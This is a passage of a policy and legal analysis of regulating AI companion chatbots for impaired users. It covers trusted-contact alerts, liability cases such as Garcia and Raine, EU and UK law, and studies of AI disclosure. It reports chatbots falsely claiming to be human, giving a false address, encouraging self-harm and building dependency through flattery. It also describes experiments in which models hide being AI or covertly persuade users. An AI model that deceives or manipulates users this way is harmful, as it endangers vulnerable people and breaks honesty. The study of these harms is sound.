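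In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the final rules for identifying vulnerable groups by age alone, and propose adding mental condition as a criterion. Without it, a 50-year-old with impaired memory gets the same protection as any other adult. But an operator can ask for a date of birth much more easily than it can assess someone's mental state.

The penalties are modest for a large company. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the highest fine at about $30,000, for violations that endanger life or health and cause harm, although regulators can also order a company to stop the service. The rules do not cover services without continuing emotional interaction, such as work assistants. The rules have been in force for less than five months, too short a time to judge whether contacting a relative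 prevents deaths or losses.

### Contacts that adults choose

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, published in May 2026, describes a voluntary alert system for adults. A user can name one adult, such as a friend, relative or caregiver, who must accept within a week. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send the notification, and OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour. A notified contact learns that self-harm came up in a worrying way but does not see the conversation. The user can remove the contact at any time.

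This design suits an adult who foresees a bad period. It would suit someone with dementia less well, because they would have to find the setting and because it covers only self-harm. Even if Bue had named Linda as his contact, it would not have alerted her to his trip to New York.

US brokerage firms have a longer record with trusted contacts. Since February 2018 their regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), has required them under Rule 4512 to make a reasonable effort to get the name of a trusted contact for each individual customer's account. The customer can refuse and still open the account. A firm can ask the contact about possible financial exploitation or the customer's health, but being named gives the contact no power over the customer's money.

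FINRA's Rule 2165 lets a firm delay a payment if it reasonably believes someone is exploiting a customer aged 65 or over. The rule also covers younger adults who the firm reasonably believes cannot protect their own interests because of an impairment. The firm can hold the payment for 15 business days and extend the hold by 10. Since 2022 it can add another 30 if it has reported the case to a state agency or a court. The firm must try to notify the trusted contact within two business days, unless it suspects the contact is the exploiter.

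| Arrangement | Who can have a proxy | Who names the proxy | What triggers contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1119 | Children | Parent and child link accounts | Credible and imminent threat of self-harm, unless the operator provides the crisis line instead |
| ChatGPT parental alerts | Teenagers | Parent and teenager link accounts | Acute distress, eating disorders, or a ban for violent activity |
| ChatGPT Trusted Contact | Adults who opt in | The user | Serious risk of self-harm |
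| China's final rules | All users of human-like companion services | The user, at registration | Self-harm, other threats to life, or major financial loss |
| FINRA rules | Individual brokerage customers | The customer, who may decline | Suspected exploitation or concern about health |

Two features of the brokerage rules would transfer well to chatbots. Firms ask every customer to name a contact, so nobody has to admit to failing memory to do so. A hold also gives the contact time to talk to the customer before the money is gone. Similarly, a chatbot operator could stop the persona from arranging a visit while the operator tries to reach a relative, though it can't keep the user at home.

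The comparison is limited because a broker sees a request to move a specific sum to a specific account, while a chatbot operator has to interpret months of jokes, fiction and complaints. A broker can also release a delayed payment later, but nobody can take back a private confession once a relative has heard it. FINRA lengthened the permitted hold after reviewing how the rule worked, which suggests firms found it useful but doesn't show how often a call to a trusted contact has prevented a loss.

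### Privacy and unsafe homes

Critics object that alerts turn a private conversation into a monitored one. All twelve state companion laws already require some monitoring, because operators must have a procedure for detecting suicidal users. An alert also tells someone the user knows, and at OpenAI it involves a review by strangers. OpenAI leaves the transcript out of the alert, which protects the user's privacy but makes the alert less informative, so the recipient has to ask what is wrong.

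Alerting a parent can be dangerous if the parent is violent, or would throw a child out for being gay. SB 1119 has an exception for serious harm, but an operator usually knows only what the child has typed, so the exception would not help a child who has never mentioned the violence. OpenAI's 2025 announcement describes no such exception. Adults are also at risk, because an abusive partner can demand to be the trusted contact. As a partial answer, operators could adopt the brokerage rule's exception, which lets a firm bypass a contact it suspects. They could also let users remove a contact secretly, although this would make it easier for a confused user to cut off someone trying to help.

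### Users who stop confiding, or have nobody to name

People who expect an alert may stop telling the chatbot anything that could trigger one, and SB 1119 requires operators to warn linked children that a parent may find out.

Research on doctors suggests that alerts could deter some teenagers from confiding in a chatbot or returning to it. In a randomised trial published in JAMA in 1997, Ford and colleagues had 562 California high school students listen to a recorded medical visit. When the doctor promised confidentiality, 47% were willing to disclose sensitive information, compared with 39% when the doctor did not mention it. When the doctor explained that there were exceptions to confidentiality, most students (62%) were still willing to return, but fewer than when the promise was unconditional (72%). The students were imagining how they would behave, and teenagers can switch chatbots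 more easily than doctors.

Supporters of alerts can reply that confiding in a chatbot does little to protect users if nobody acts on what they say. That is convincing for a teenager who describes a plan for suicide, but less so for one who finds some relief in talking and would otherwise talk to nobody. A narrow trigger, such as the one in SB 1119, gives fewer users a reason to stop confiding. The concern that alerts discourage confiding applies less to someone with dementia who forgets that alerts exist, but that person has also lost the chance to decide what to keep private.

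Some users have no suitable contact. Some children live in care or have parents who won't link an account, and some adults turned to a companion chatbot because they had lost the people they might have named. An operator could let these users name a social worker or professional carer, if that person agreed. A crisis line remains the better option for users who still have no one to alert.

### Adults who keep the right to decide

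An adult with decision-making capacity is entitled to keep secrets from relatives and to make choices those relatives think foolish. If operators alerted relatives whenever an older person behaved unwisely, they would be treating age as a sign of incapacity, which many older users would reasonably resent.

Letting users name a contact in advance answers much of this objection. Someone with early dementia may be able to decide who should be called if they seem to be in danger, long before a crisis in which they could no longer make that decision. Alerting that contact would then follow their own decision. They could also choose what the alerts cover, so one person might include large payments and another only threats to life.

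If users can remove a trusted contact whenever they like, someone whose judgement is failing, or whom a persuasive companion chatbot has turned against their family, can do so just when an alert would matter most. An operator could offer a waiting period of a week or two before a removal takes effect. Users would have to agree to it beforehand, and anyone whose contact had become abusive would need to be able to remove them immediately.

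Choosing a contact in advance also depends on someone asking the user to do it. A person who thinks a chatbot is a woman in New York has no reason to look for a safety setting in an AI product. Brokers ask for a contact when a customer opens an account, and Chinese operators must ask at registration. Meta could have asked Bue long before he became confused, and he might well have named Linda. But she would have heard about the trip in time only if the alerts also covered plans to meet the chatbot in person.

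## The case for a duty of care and liability

Bue's death was widely reported before New York, California, Washington and Connecticut passed their design laws, yet none of the four laws mentions a chatbot's invitation to meet. Supporters of a duty of care expect such gaps because lawmakers can't list every hazard in advance. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, including harm from hazards not listed in any law, with liability for failing to do so.

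The duty also depends on who the operator can foresee using the chatbot. An operator that knows children and confused older people use its product can't design it only for alert adults. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, add that some vulnerabilities develop during a relationship with a companion chatbot, so a law that names fixed vulnerable groups will miss some people. A lonely adult who was well in January may be dependent by June. Legislators can't see this happen, but the operator can look for signs of it in the chat logs.

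### Negligence, failure to warn and defective design

An injured user in the United States can bring three main kinds of claim, though the details vary by state. In a negligence claim, the user must show that the operator owed a duty, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused an injury. In a failure-to-warn claim, the user argues that the product needed a warning, or a better one. In a design claim, the user argues that the product's design made it unreasonably dangerous.

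A failure-to-warn claim works poorly for people who can't use warnings, because the plaintiff has to show that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury. If a man with dementia would have forgotten any notice within minutes, a better notice would not have prevented his injury, and his claim fails. His family would do better to argue that the operator should have warned them, or that the design was defective.

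The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the best-known statement of the design rule in 1998, in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. Courts may reject the Restatement but often follow it. It treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. The official commentary adds that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". A maker that can reasonably design out a risk must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. If no such design exists, an adequate warning is normally enough.

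The commentary's reasons resemble the five steps from screen to decision. A warning may not reach some users, and others may not pay attention or may lack the motivation to follow it. The previous Restatement, from 1965, let a seller assume that people would read and heed a warning.

*Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998) is an example of the newer rule. A mechanic in Texas mounted a 16-inch tyre on a slightly larger rim, and it exploded. The tyre had a prominent label warning against this, with a picture of a worker thrown into the air. The Texas Supreme Court still upheld the finding of a design defect, because there was evidence that competitors already used a safer design.

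Some states don't follow the Restatement. Florida's highest court prefers to ask whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. California lets a plaintiff use that test or a second one. Under the second, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The choice of test matters for impaired users because an "ordinary consumer", like the reasonable person in SB 243, may have no trouble with a chatbot that badly confuses someone with dementia. A court that weighs risks against benefits counts the injuries of a small group even if everyone else is unharmed.

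### A worked example of reasonable care

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that reasonable care requires a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the injury multiplied by the injury's size. Suppose a design limit costs an operator $200,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 million injury by five percentage points. The expected saving is $500,000 a year (0.05 × $10 million), which is more than the limit costs, so an operator that leaves it out has probably not taken reasonable care.

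The operator might reply that it already displays a notice. Suppose the notice costs $5,000 a year and lowers risk by two percentage points, all among alert users, which saves $200,000. The notice then saves $40 for each dollar spent, compared with $2.50 for the design limit, so it looks like a much better buy.

But the operator can adopt both the notice and the design limit. If the notice leaves impaired users' risk unchanged, and the design limit's five-point reduction comes entirely from those users, adding the limit still saves $500,000 at a cost of $200,000. The operator can therefore be negligent for providing only the notice, even if the notice is cheap and well worth having.

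The result would change if notices worked better for impaired users. The limit is worth its $200,000 cost only if it reduces risk by at least two percentage points ($200,000 ÷ $10 million). If the notice already protected most of these users and the limit removed only one more point, it would save $100,000, and the operator could reasonably do without it. The cost of a limit also includes what other users lose. If they lost companionship worth $400,000 a year to them, the full cost would be $600,000, more than the cost of the injuries the limit prevents.

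Nobody has measured these quantities for a real chatbot, and juries rarely see such precise figures. The comparison is still easy for some limits that take little effort to add, such as a rule against giving out a false home address.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The first major US ruling on these questions came in the lawsuit that Megan Garcia brought over her son, Sewell Setzer, the 14-year-old Florida boy. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, asked the judge to dismiss the case. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) reproduces the company's arguments that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output, that product liability does not apply to a service or to intangible ideas, and that the company owed no legal duty.

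In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling settled no facts.

Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody or control of Sewell. She based their duty of care on the company's control over the app, but cited no authority for treating that as enough. The judge turned to a broader Florida rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others must reduce it or take precautions. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the risks, and they were in a position to control them.

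The app counted as a product only for claims about its design, such as its failure to check ages, its lack of a way to report problems, and characters programmed with human mannerisms. It did not count as one for claims about the "ideas or expressions within the app." Design and expression will be hard to separate in a chatbot. The reply "I'm REAL" that Bue received is an expression, but it may also result from a design decision to build a persona that never admits to being software.

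The failure-to-warn claim survived because Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known the dangers. The defendants objected that she hadn't shown she habitually read warnings, but the judge found no authority requiring her to show this. The judge also noted that under Florida law, a plaintiff who failed to read a product's label can't win a failure-to-warn claim. That rule could hurt users who can't read a notice as well as those who don't bother to.

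Garcia also alleged deception. According to her complaint, many characters insisted they were real people, and Sewell "did not have the maturity or neurological capacity to understand" that his favourite was not one. The judge allowed this claim too, but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

She did not decide whether the app's own disclaimers were a defence. On 7 January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. The court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy reported for CNN, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, that the agreement covers the company, its two founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four similar cases. No jury will now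 weigh the app's disclaimers against its characters' claims to be human, and the May ruling does not bind other courts.

### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the cases joined to it

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes an allegation that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it to cut off conversations about self-harm. If that is true, the Raines can point to a safer design that the company had already built for another purpose.

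OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 response, it said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). It also relied on its terms of use and on a help page that tells people not to trust the chatbot's output without checking it. These are disclaimers about reliability and permitted use. Disclosing that ChatGPT is an AI would not answer the Raines' claim, because the claim doesn't depend on Adam having mistaken it for a person.

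No court has ruled on those disclaimers. In February 2026 a California judge granted a petition to coordinate *Raine* with other suits against OpenAI (Superior Court of California, 2026). The judge put all 12 suits on hold until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in October lawyers filed four more suits, which they expected to join the group.

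OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in the coordinated cases. According to a May 2026 article in the National Law Review, this description would defeat the product claims if a court accepted it. The negligence claims would probably survive. One California judge held that social media platforms were not products but still let a negligence claim against them proceed. According to the same article, AI companies are highly unlikely to be protected by Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what other people post.

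Two other suits concern adults with serious mental illness or delusions. A disabled man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking and led to a suicide attempt (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*). The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, alleges defective design and failure to warn. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to put the estate's case on hold for a related state case (Daily Journal, 2026). The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether OpenAI was responsible.

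### Duties of care in US bills and state law

Congress could settle whether AI systems are products or services. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify them as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for unreasonable design, inadequate warnings or an unreasonably dangerous product. Developers could not use contract terms to waive that liability, which would weaken a defence based on terms of use. The bill also presumes that a risk is not "open and obvious" to anyone under 18, but it does not extend that presumption to adults with dementia.

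The Kids Online Safety Act, as introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would require platforms to use reasonable care in their design features to prevent listed harms to minors, including suicidal behaviour and compulsive use, where those harms were reasonably foreseeable. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce this duty, and families could not sue under it. The bill was written with social media in mind, and much of its coverage depends on whether a service hosts users' posts, so a chatbot that talks to one person at a time might fall outside it.

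Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Democrats, who have promised to investigate AI companies, will then hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That may help a new liability bill, though President Trump could still veto it.

Under Oregon's companion law, which takes effect in 2027, if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has offered crisis resources, the operator must intervene further, based on "clinical best practices and expertise". Tobey and colleagues found only one other companion law that refers even indirectly to clinical practice, Hawaii's, which requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts. A clinical standard can improve as knowledge does, without a new statute. But clinicians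 developed crisis care for people to deliver, and experts may disagree about what good practice means for software. The standard also would not have helped Bue, who never expressed any wish to die.

### British and European duties

The UK's Online Safety Act requires services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and, if children are likely to use them, of content that is harmful to children. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In November 2024 the regulator, Ofcom, explained that the Act covers pornographic chatbots, chatbots that search several websites, and chatbots on services where users share content or their own chatbots with each other. A companion chatbot that did none of these things and only talked privately with its user was outside the Act. The government announced in February 2026 that it would extend the illegal-content duties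 to every chatbot. That should help users whose chatbots encourage them to kill themselves, because encouraging suicide is a crime in the UK. But a chatbot's false claim to be human is not usually illegal content.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing impaired users directly. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system also materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be the system's objective or its effect, so a regulator need not prove that the company intended it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. An operator can't comply with this ban by displaying a notice, as it can with the duty to disclose in Article 50.

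The ban applies only to AI that "exploits" a vulnerability, and it isn't clear that a chatbot exploits dementia if it flatters all its users alike, even though the flattery does more damage to someone with dementia. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices also exclude loneliness as such from the vulnerabilities covered, so many companion users are outside the ban unless they are also very young, old or disabled. Teo and colleagues argue more generally that the Act is badly suited to unintended harms that build up over a relationship.

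EU consumer law has its own test for vulnerable people. Courts normally judge whether a commercial practice is unfair by its effect on the average consumer. But some practices are likely to distort the economic behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee this, Article 5(3) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires courts to judge the practice by its effect on the average member of that group.

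This would let a court ask how a companion chatbot's plea for the user not to leave affects a typical person with dementia. But the word "only" is an obstacle, because the same plea also works on many healthy adults, and a company could argue that the ordinary test applies. The directive also concerns economic decisions. The Commission interprets these broadly enough to include continuing to use a free service, but a decision to catch a train to New York is harder to classify as economic.

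A new EU Product Liability Directive gives injured people another way to claim compensation, but only for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers medically recognised psychological harm. Its preamble states that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, which is similar to the Restatement's position. Courts may presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

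| Law or bill | Whom it protects | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (US) | Anyone an AI product injures | Reasonable care in design and warnings; no unreasonably dangerous products | Bill |
| Kids Online Safety Act (US, Senate text of 2025) | Minors | Reasonable care in design features to prevent listed harms | Bill |
| Oregon companion law | Users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts | Further intervention based on clinical best practice | Takes effect in 2027 |
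| Online Safety Act (UK) | Users of covered services, with extra duties for children | Assess and reduce risks from illegal or harmful content | In force, but covers only some chatbots as first enacted |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) (EU) | People vulnerable through age, disability or social or economic situation | No exploitation that is likely to cause significant harm | In force |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (EU) | Consumers, including identifiable vulnerable groups | No unfair practices, judged by the group's average member if only that group is affected | In force |
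| Product Liability Directive (EU) | Anyone a defective product injures | Compensation for harm from defective software | Applies to products marketed after 9 December |

### Treating operators as fiduciaries

Some scholars want to go beyond reasonable care. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, must put another person's interests ahead of their own. In 2016 the law professor Jack Balkin proposed similar duties for companies that hold people's personal data, and the argument extends readily to a chatbot that invites a user's confidences. Frei and Sparzynski credit Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, with suggesting a duty of loyalty for providers of AI companions, who would have to ensure safety, respond to emergencies and prevent harmful dependency. North Carolina's proposed SB 624 includes obligations of this kind.

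A duty of loyalty differs from a duty of care in cases where nobody has been hurt yet. Suppose an operator discovers that lonely people come back for longer sessions when the chatbot says it misses them. A court applying a duty of care would ask whether the messages foreseeably cause injury, but to find a breach of a duty of loyalty it would need to find only that the operator was pursuing its own revenue at the users' expense. A duty of loyalty therefore suits people with cognitive impairment, who often cannot tell when someone is taking advantage of them.

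In 2019, the law professors Lina Khan and David Pozen argued against Balkin's proposal, saying that a company's directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, who profit from the practices the new duty would forbid. Doctors who are paid for each treatment also have a conflict of interest, and the law still requires them to act in their patients' interests. But a doctor can usually tell what recovery looks like. It is much less clear whether spending two hours a night with a chatbot companion he enjoys serves a widower's interests, and an operator required to decide that for him would take on a role he never gave it. A narrower duty, forbidding only practices such as guilt-tripping a user who wants to leave, would avoid most of this difficulty but would closely resemble a design limit.

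### Uncertainty about what the law requires

A broad duty gives operators little advance warning of what they must do. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* suggested that plaintiffs' lawyers in suits like *Garcia* could "overrun and extinguish the AI industry", but also that early victories may be giving plaintiffs false hope. FIRE, a free speech group, asked for an early appeal in *Garcia* in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) because doubt about what the First Amendment protects can itself discourage people from speaking.

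Makers of cars and drugs have long worked under similar standards, and operators would not have to guess at every requirement. A legislature can set minimum rules for known hazards, as California did with session limits, and leave the duty of care to cover the rest. It can also create a safe harbour for companies that meet a published standard, though the standard might then shield them as much as the notice did. The First Amendment question is harder, because a jury award for what a chatbot told someone restricts its output just as a statute does.

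### Proving that the chatbot caused the harm

People who come to harm while using chatbots were often already ill, isolated or suicidal. OpenAI's defence in *Raine* relies on this, and general research can't yet refute that defence. JCOTS found a growing number of correlations, but little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population.

In court, however, the question is whether the design was a substantial factor in one person's injury, so a plaintiff doesn't have to prove anything about the population. A chatbot also leaves a fuller record than most products do. In Bue's case, the transcripts preserve the false answer and the address, and his family can describe the trip that followed. The claim is strong, but Meta could still argue that a fall near a parking lot might happen to anyone on any errand. A court would have to decide whether an injury on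 the journey is one of the dangers that make it unreasonable to send a confused man to a nonexistent apartment at night.

Harm without physical injury is harder to sue over. According to an article on Mondaq, a federal judge dismissed addiction claims against the betting company DraftKings in December 2025, holding that New York law requires physical injury for product liability. Under that rule, a user who spent a year's savings on a companion chatbot and lost every friend because of it would have no product liability claim.

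Operators can also argue that they could not have foreseen the harm. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). This defence would be less convincing in a case about a child's misunderstanding. Experts have told Fortune (2026) that teenagers may struggle to understand the limits of chatbots, so an operator could hardly claim that such a misunderstanding was unforeseeable.

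### Withdrawal of useful services

Liability can drive out products that do more good than harm. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine led two of its three American makers to leave the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. A chatbot operator facing claims from impaired users might likewise refuse to serve anyone who mentions a diagnosis, or end every conversation that turns to grief. Older people who find a companion chatbot comforting would then lose it because of injuries to others.

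A court that weighs benefits against risks should take this into account, as in the example where the loss of companionship outweighed the benefit of the design limit. That protects a careful operator from liability, but only after it has paid to defend itself at trial. Congress dealt with the vaccine problem in 1986 by setting up a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without proof of fault. A similar fund for chatbots would be harder to run, because doctors can list the recognised injuries from a vaccine, but nobody has such a list for companion chatbots.

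### Compensation after the injury

A lawsuit comes too late for a person who has died. Lawsuits are also slow, and the Raines' case is still pending more than 15 months after they filed it. People with cognitive impairment are especially unlikely to sue, since they may not realise that a chatbot has harmed them or remember what it told them.

Supporters answer that companies design their products differently when they expect to pay for injuries. In the worked example, such an operator saves money by adopting the design limit before anyone is hurt. The incentive is weaker if most victims never sue. If only one in five sued, the operator's expected saving would fall from $500,000 to $100,000, and leaving the limit out would be cheaper.

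Public enforcement can help because it doesn't depend on an impaired user finding a lawyer. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly alleging that it had presented its products as safer than they were, and Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight complaints also describe ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human emotion as ways of building dependency. Legislators can also impose duties that apply before any injury, such as the risk assessments and audits in California's SB 1119, and keep liability for the hazards those checks miss.

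## Does being told it is an AI change what adults do?

What the law should require beyond a notice depends partly on how well a notice works. This is easiest to test on healthy adults, who can read a notice, understand it and remember it for at least a few minutes. A notice might correct adults who think they are talking to a person, and how much that helps depends on how often adults make this mistake. It might also prompt them to act on something they already know, as Alex Bores says reminders do.

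### How often adults mistake a chatbot for a person

Most tests of whether people can tell a machine from a person are based on Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a judge exchanges text messages with hidden partners and tries to identify the machine. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a version in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. When the partner was a model, players guessed correctly in 60% of games, not much better than chance. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that this was a very simple version of the test, in which human judges do poorly.

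Judges also do badly when they have to choose between a person and a model. In a study published in PNAS in May 2026, they picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time (Popular AI, 2026, *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how*). The researchers had given the model a personality to play, and models were more convincing when told to act like ordinary people than when they sounded like polished assistants. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones, one of the researchers, advises people to be much less confident that strangers online are human. Operators of companion chatbots also give them personas, so Billie had the same kind of advantage as GPT-4.5.

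Newer models are harder to spot. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,824 people to judge pairs of short answers to questions about a story, one from a person and one from a model. The researchers measured how well the judges could tell the answers apart using d′, on which 0 means guessing. When asked to pick the human answer, judges scored 1.10 against GPT-4 but only 0.27 against GPT-5. A score of 0.27 corresponds to being right about 55% to 58% of the time. When asked to pick GPT-5's answer instead, judges scored 0.77.

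A simple statistical model could tell GPT-5's answers from human ones with about 93% accuracy, using clues such as punctuation and typing errors. People failed to use those clues even when they were trying to, and someone enjoying a conversation has little reason to look for them.

People detected machines more often by voice in *Human or Machine?* (2026). In English, listeners judged artificial speakers to be human 0% to 38% of the time, and real speakers 87% of the time. The systems were of GPT-4o's generation, so newer ones may fool more people.

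The judges in these tests knew that a machine might be present. Ordinary users often don't, but they have other clues, such as the name of the app. In a survey for *RealityTest* (2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, 62.6% of 503 UK adults said they had been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. About 90% of the experiences they described involved customer service. The researchers also searched Reddit for riskier cases, but only 7 of their 356 reports in total concerned AI companions or therapy. Mistakes about companions could still be common, because someone who is sure that a companion is human has no uncertainty to report.

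### Finding out by asking

A user who has doubts can ask the chatbot, as Bue did. Earlier informal tests could not show how often chatbots answer truthfully, but *RealityTest* gives a much better idea. The researchers asked 784 people from 49 countries what they would say to find out whether a partner was an AI. Only 31% of the replies asked directly. Others asked questions like "Are you married?" or requested a video call, and 37% made no explicit attempt to find out.

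The researchers then asked 17 text models the direct questions, with each model playing a role such as a bank's customer service agent or a companion. The role instructions did not mention disclosure. The share of answers that clearly disclosed that the model was an AI ranged from 8% to 92%, depending on the model. For six voice models, the range was 10% to 57%. Evasive answers counted as failures, so not every failure was a false claim to be human. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o and 86% for the later GPT-5.1, which suggests that developers can greatly improve it. But a single instruction to hide being an AI brought even the best models below 30%.

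The wording of the question explained more of the variation among text models' answers than the choice of model did. This matters for someone like Bue, who asked whether Billie was "real". *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same institute, argued that a model should always answer truthfully when someone asks whether it is human, but may answer "Are you my girlfriend?" in character. Bue's question falls between the two.

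Gausen and colleagues favour truthful answers when users ask whether they are talking to an AI, partly because a company that builds a service on someone else's model can leave out the on-screen label. But a label reaches people who would never think to ask.

### An experiment with three levels of disclosure

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested such a label in live conversations during the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply. They asked 1,500 UK adults for their views on one of 60 policy issues. Each then chatted with a version of GPT-5.6 that argued for a particular position. Its instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing that goal. After two to six rounds, participants gave their views again.

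The control group saw an ordinary chat window. Another group first saw a card with the EU's badge for AI-generated content and a note that their partner was "an AI chatbot, not a person". They had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds, and banners above and below the chat repeated the message throughout.

The remaining participants saw the same card with an added intent disclosure, a statement of what the chatbot has been told to achieve. This one warned that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", named the position the chatbot would argue for, and quoted its instructions, including the instruction to conceal its goal. The chatbot had no information about which version a participant had seen, so it could not adapt.

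Support for the chatbot's position, measured from 0 to 100, rose by 12.6 points in the control group, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the intent disclosure.

The difference between 12.6 and 13.1 is not statistically significant, but that alone would not show that the label was ineffective, because an experiment can be too small or too noisy to detect a real effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test, which assumes an effect at least as large as a chosen margin unless the data rule it out. Before collecting any data, they set the margin at 3.7 points and committed to calling the label equivalent to no label only if they could rule out a larger effect. They then ran two tests, one for whether the data were compatible with the label lowering persuasion by at least 3.7 points and one for whether they were compatible with an increase of at least that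 much.

The data were incompatible with an effect of 3.7 points or more in either direction (p = .002). After adjusting for participants' initial views, the researchers estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08, well inside that margin. The margin was generous, because a fall of 3.7 points would have removed 29% of the chatbot's influence. The confidence interval is more informative, because it suggests the label could have reduced that influence by about a sixth, but not by much more.

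Few participants can have missed the label, since 97.8% of those shown it said afterwards that they remembered it. This may overstate how many noticed it, because 29.5% of the control group also said they remembered a label, although they had not been shown one. But if people who overlooked the real label were just as likely to make this mistake, about 97% of those shown it still noticed it ((0.978 − 0.295) ÷ (1 − 0.295)).

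The label probably made no difference because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In the control group, 98% said they had been talking to an AI chatbot. They probably worked this out from the polished, fact-filled replies.

The banners also partly test Bores's claim about reminders. If he is right, participants should have felt less warmly towards a chatbot that constantly displayed a label. They rated it 1.35 points warmer on a 100-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But this is weak evidence about companion chatbots, because a short policy debate gives people little time to become attached.

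### Telling users what the chatbot is for

The intent disclosure gave participants new information, and those who saw it were more likely to argue back. Of these participants, 15.5% wrote a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced" at least once, compared with 7.1% of the control group. Participants who saw the disclosure also rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. They still wrote slightly more messages than the control group. The disclosure seems to have made the same conversation less persuasive, though half of the chatbot's influence remained.

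Participants were less likely to remember the intent disclosure than the label, and 79.1% recalled it. The disclosure reduced persuasion by an average of 6.7 points among everyone who saw it. If it affected only those who remembered it, the reduction among them was about 8.6 points. The participants had already passed a writing task and at least one of two attention checks, and they had seen the card only a short time before. About a fifth still could not recall its main point, so an intent disclosure is likely to work poorly for anyone with a weak memory.

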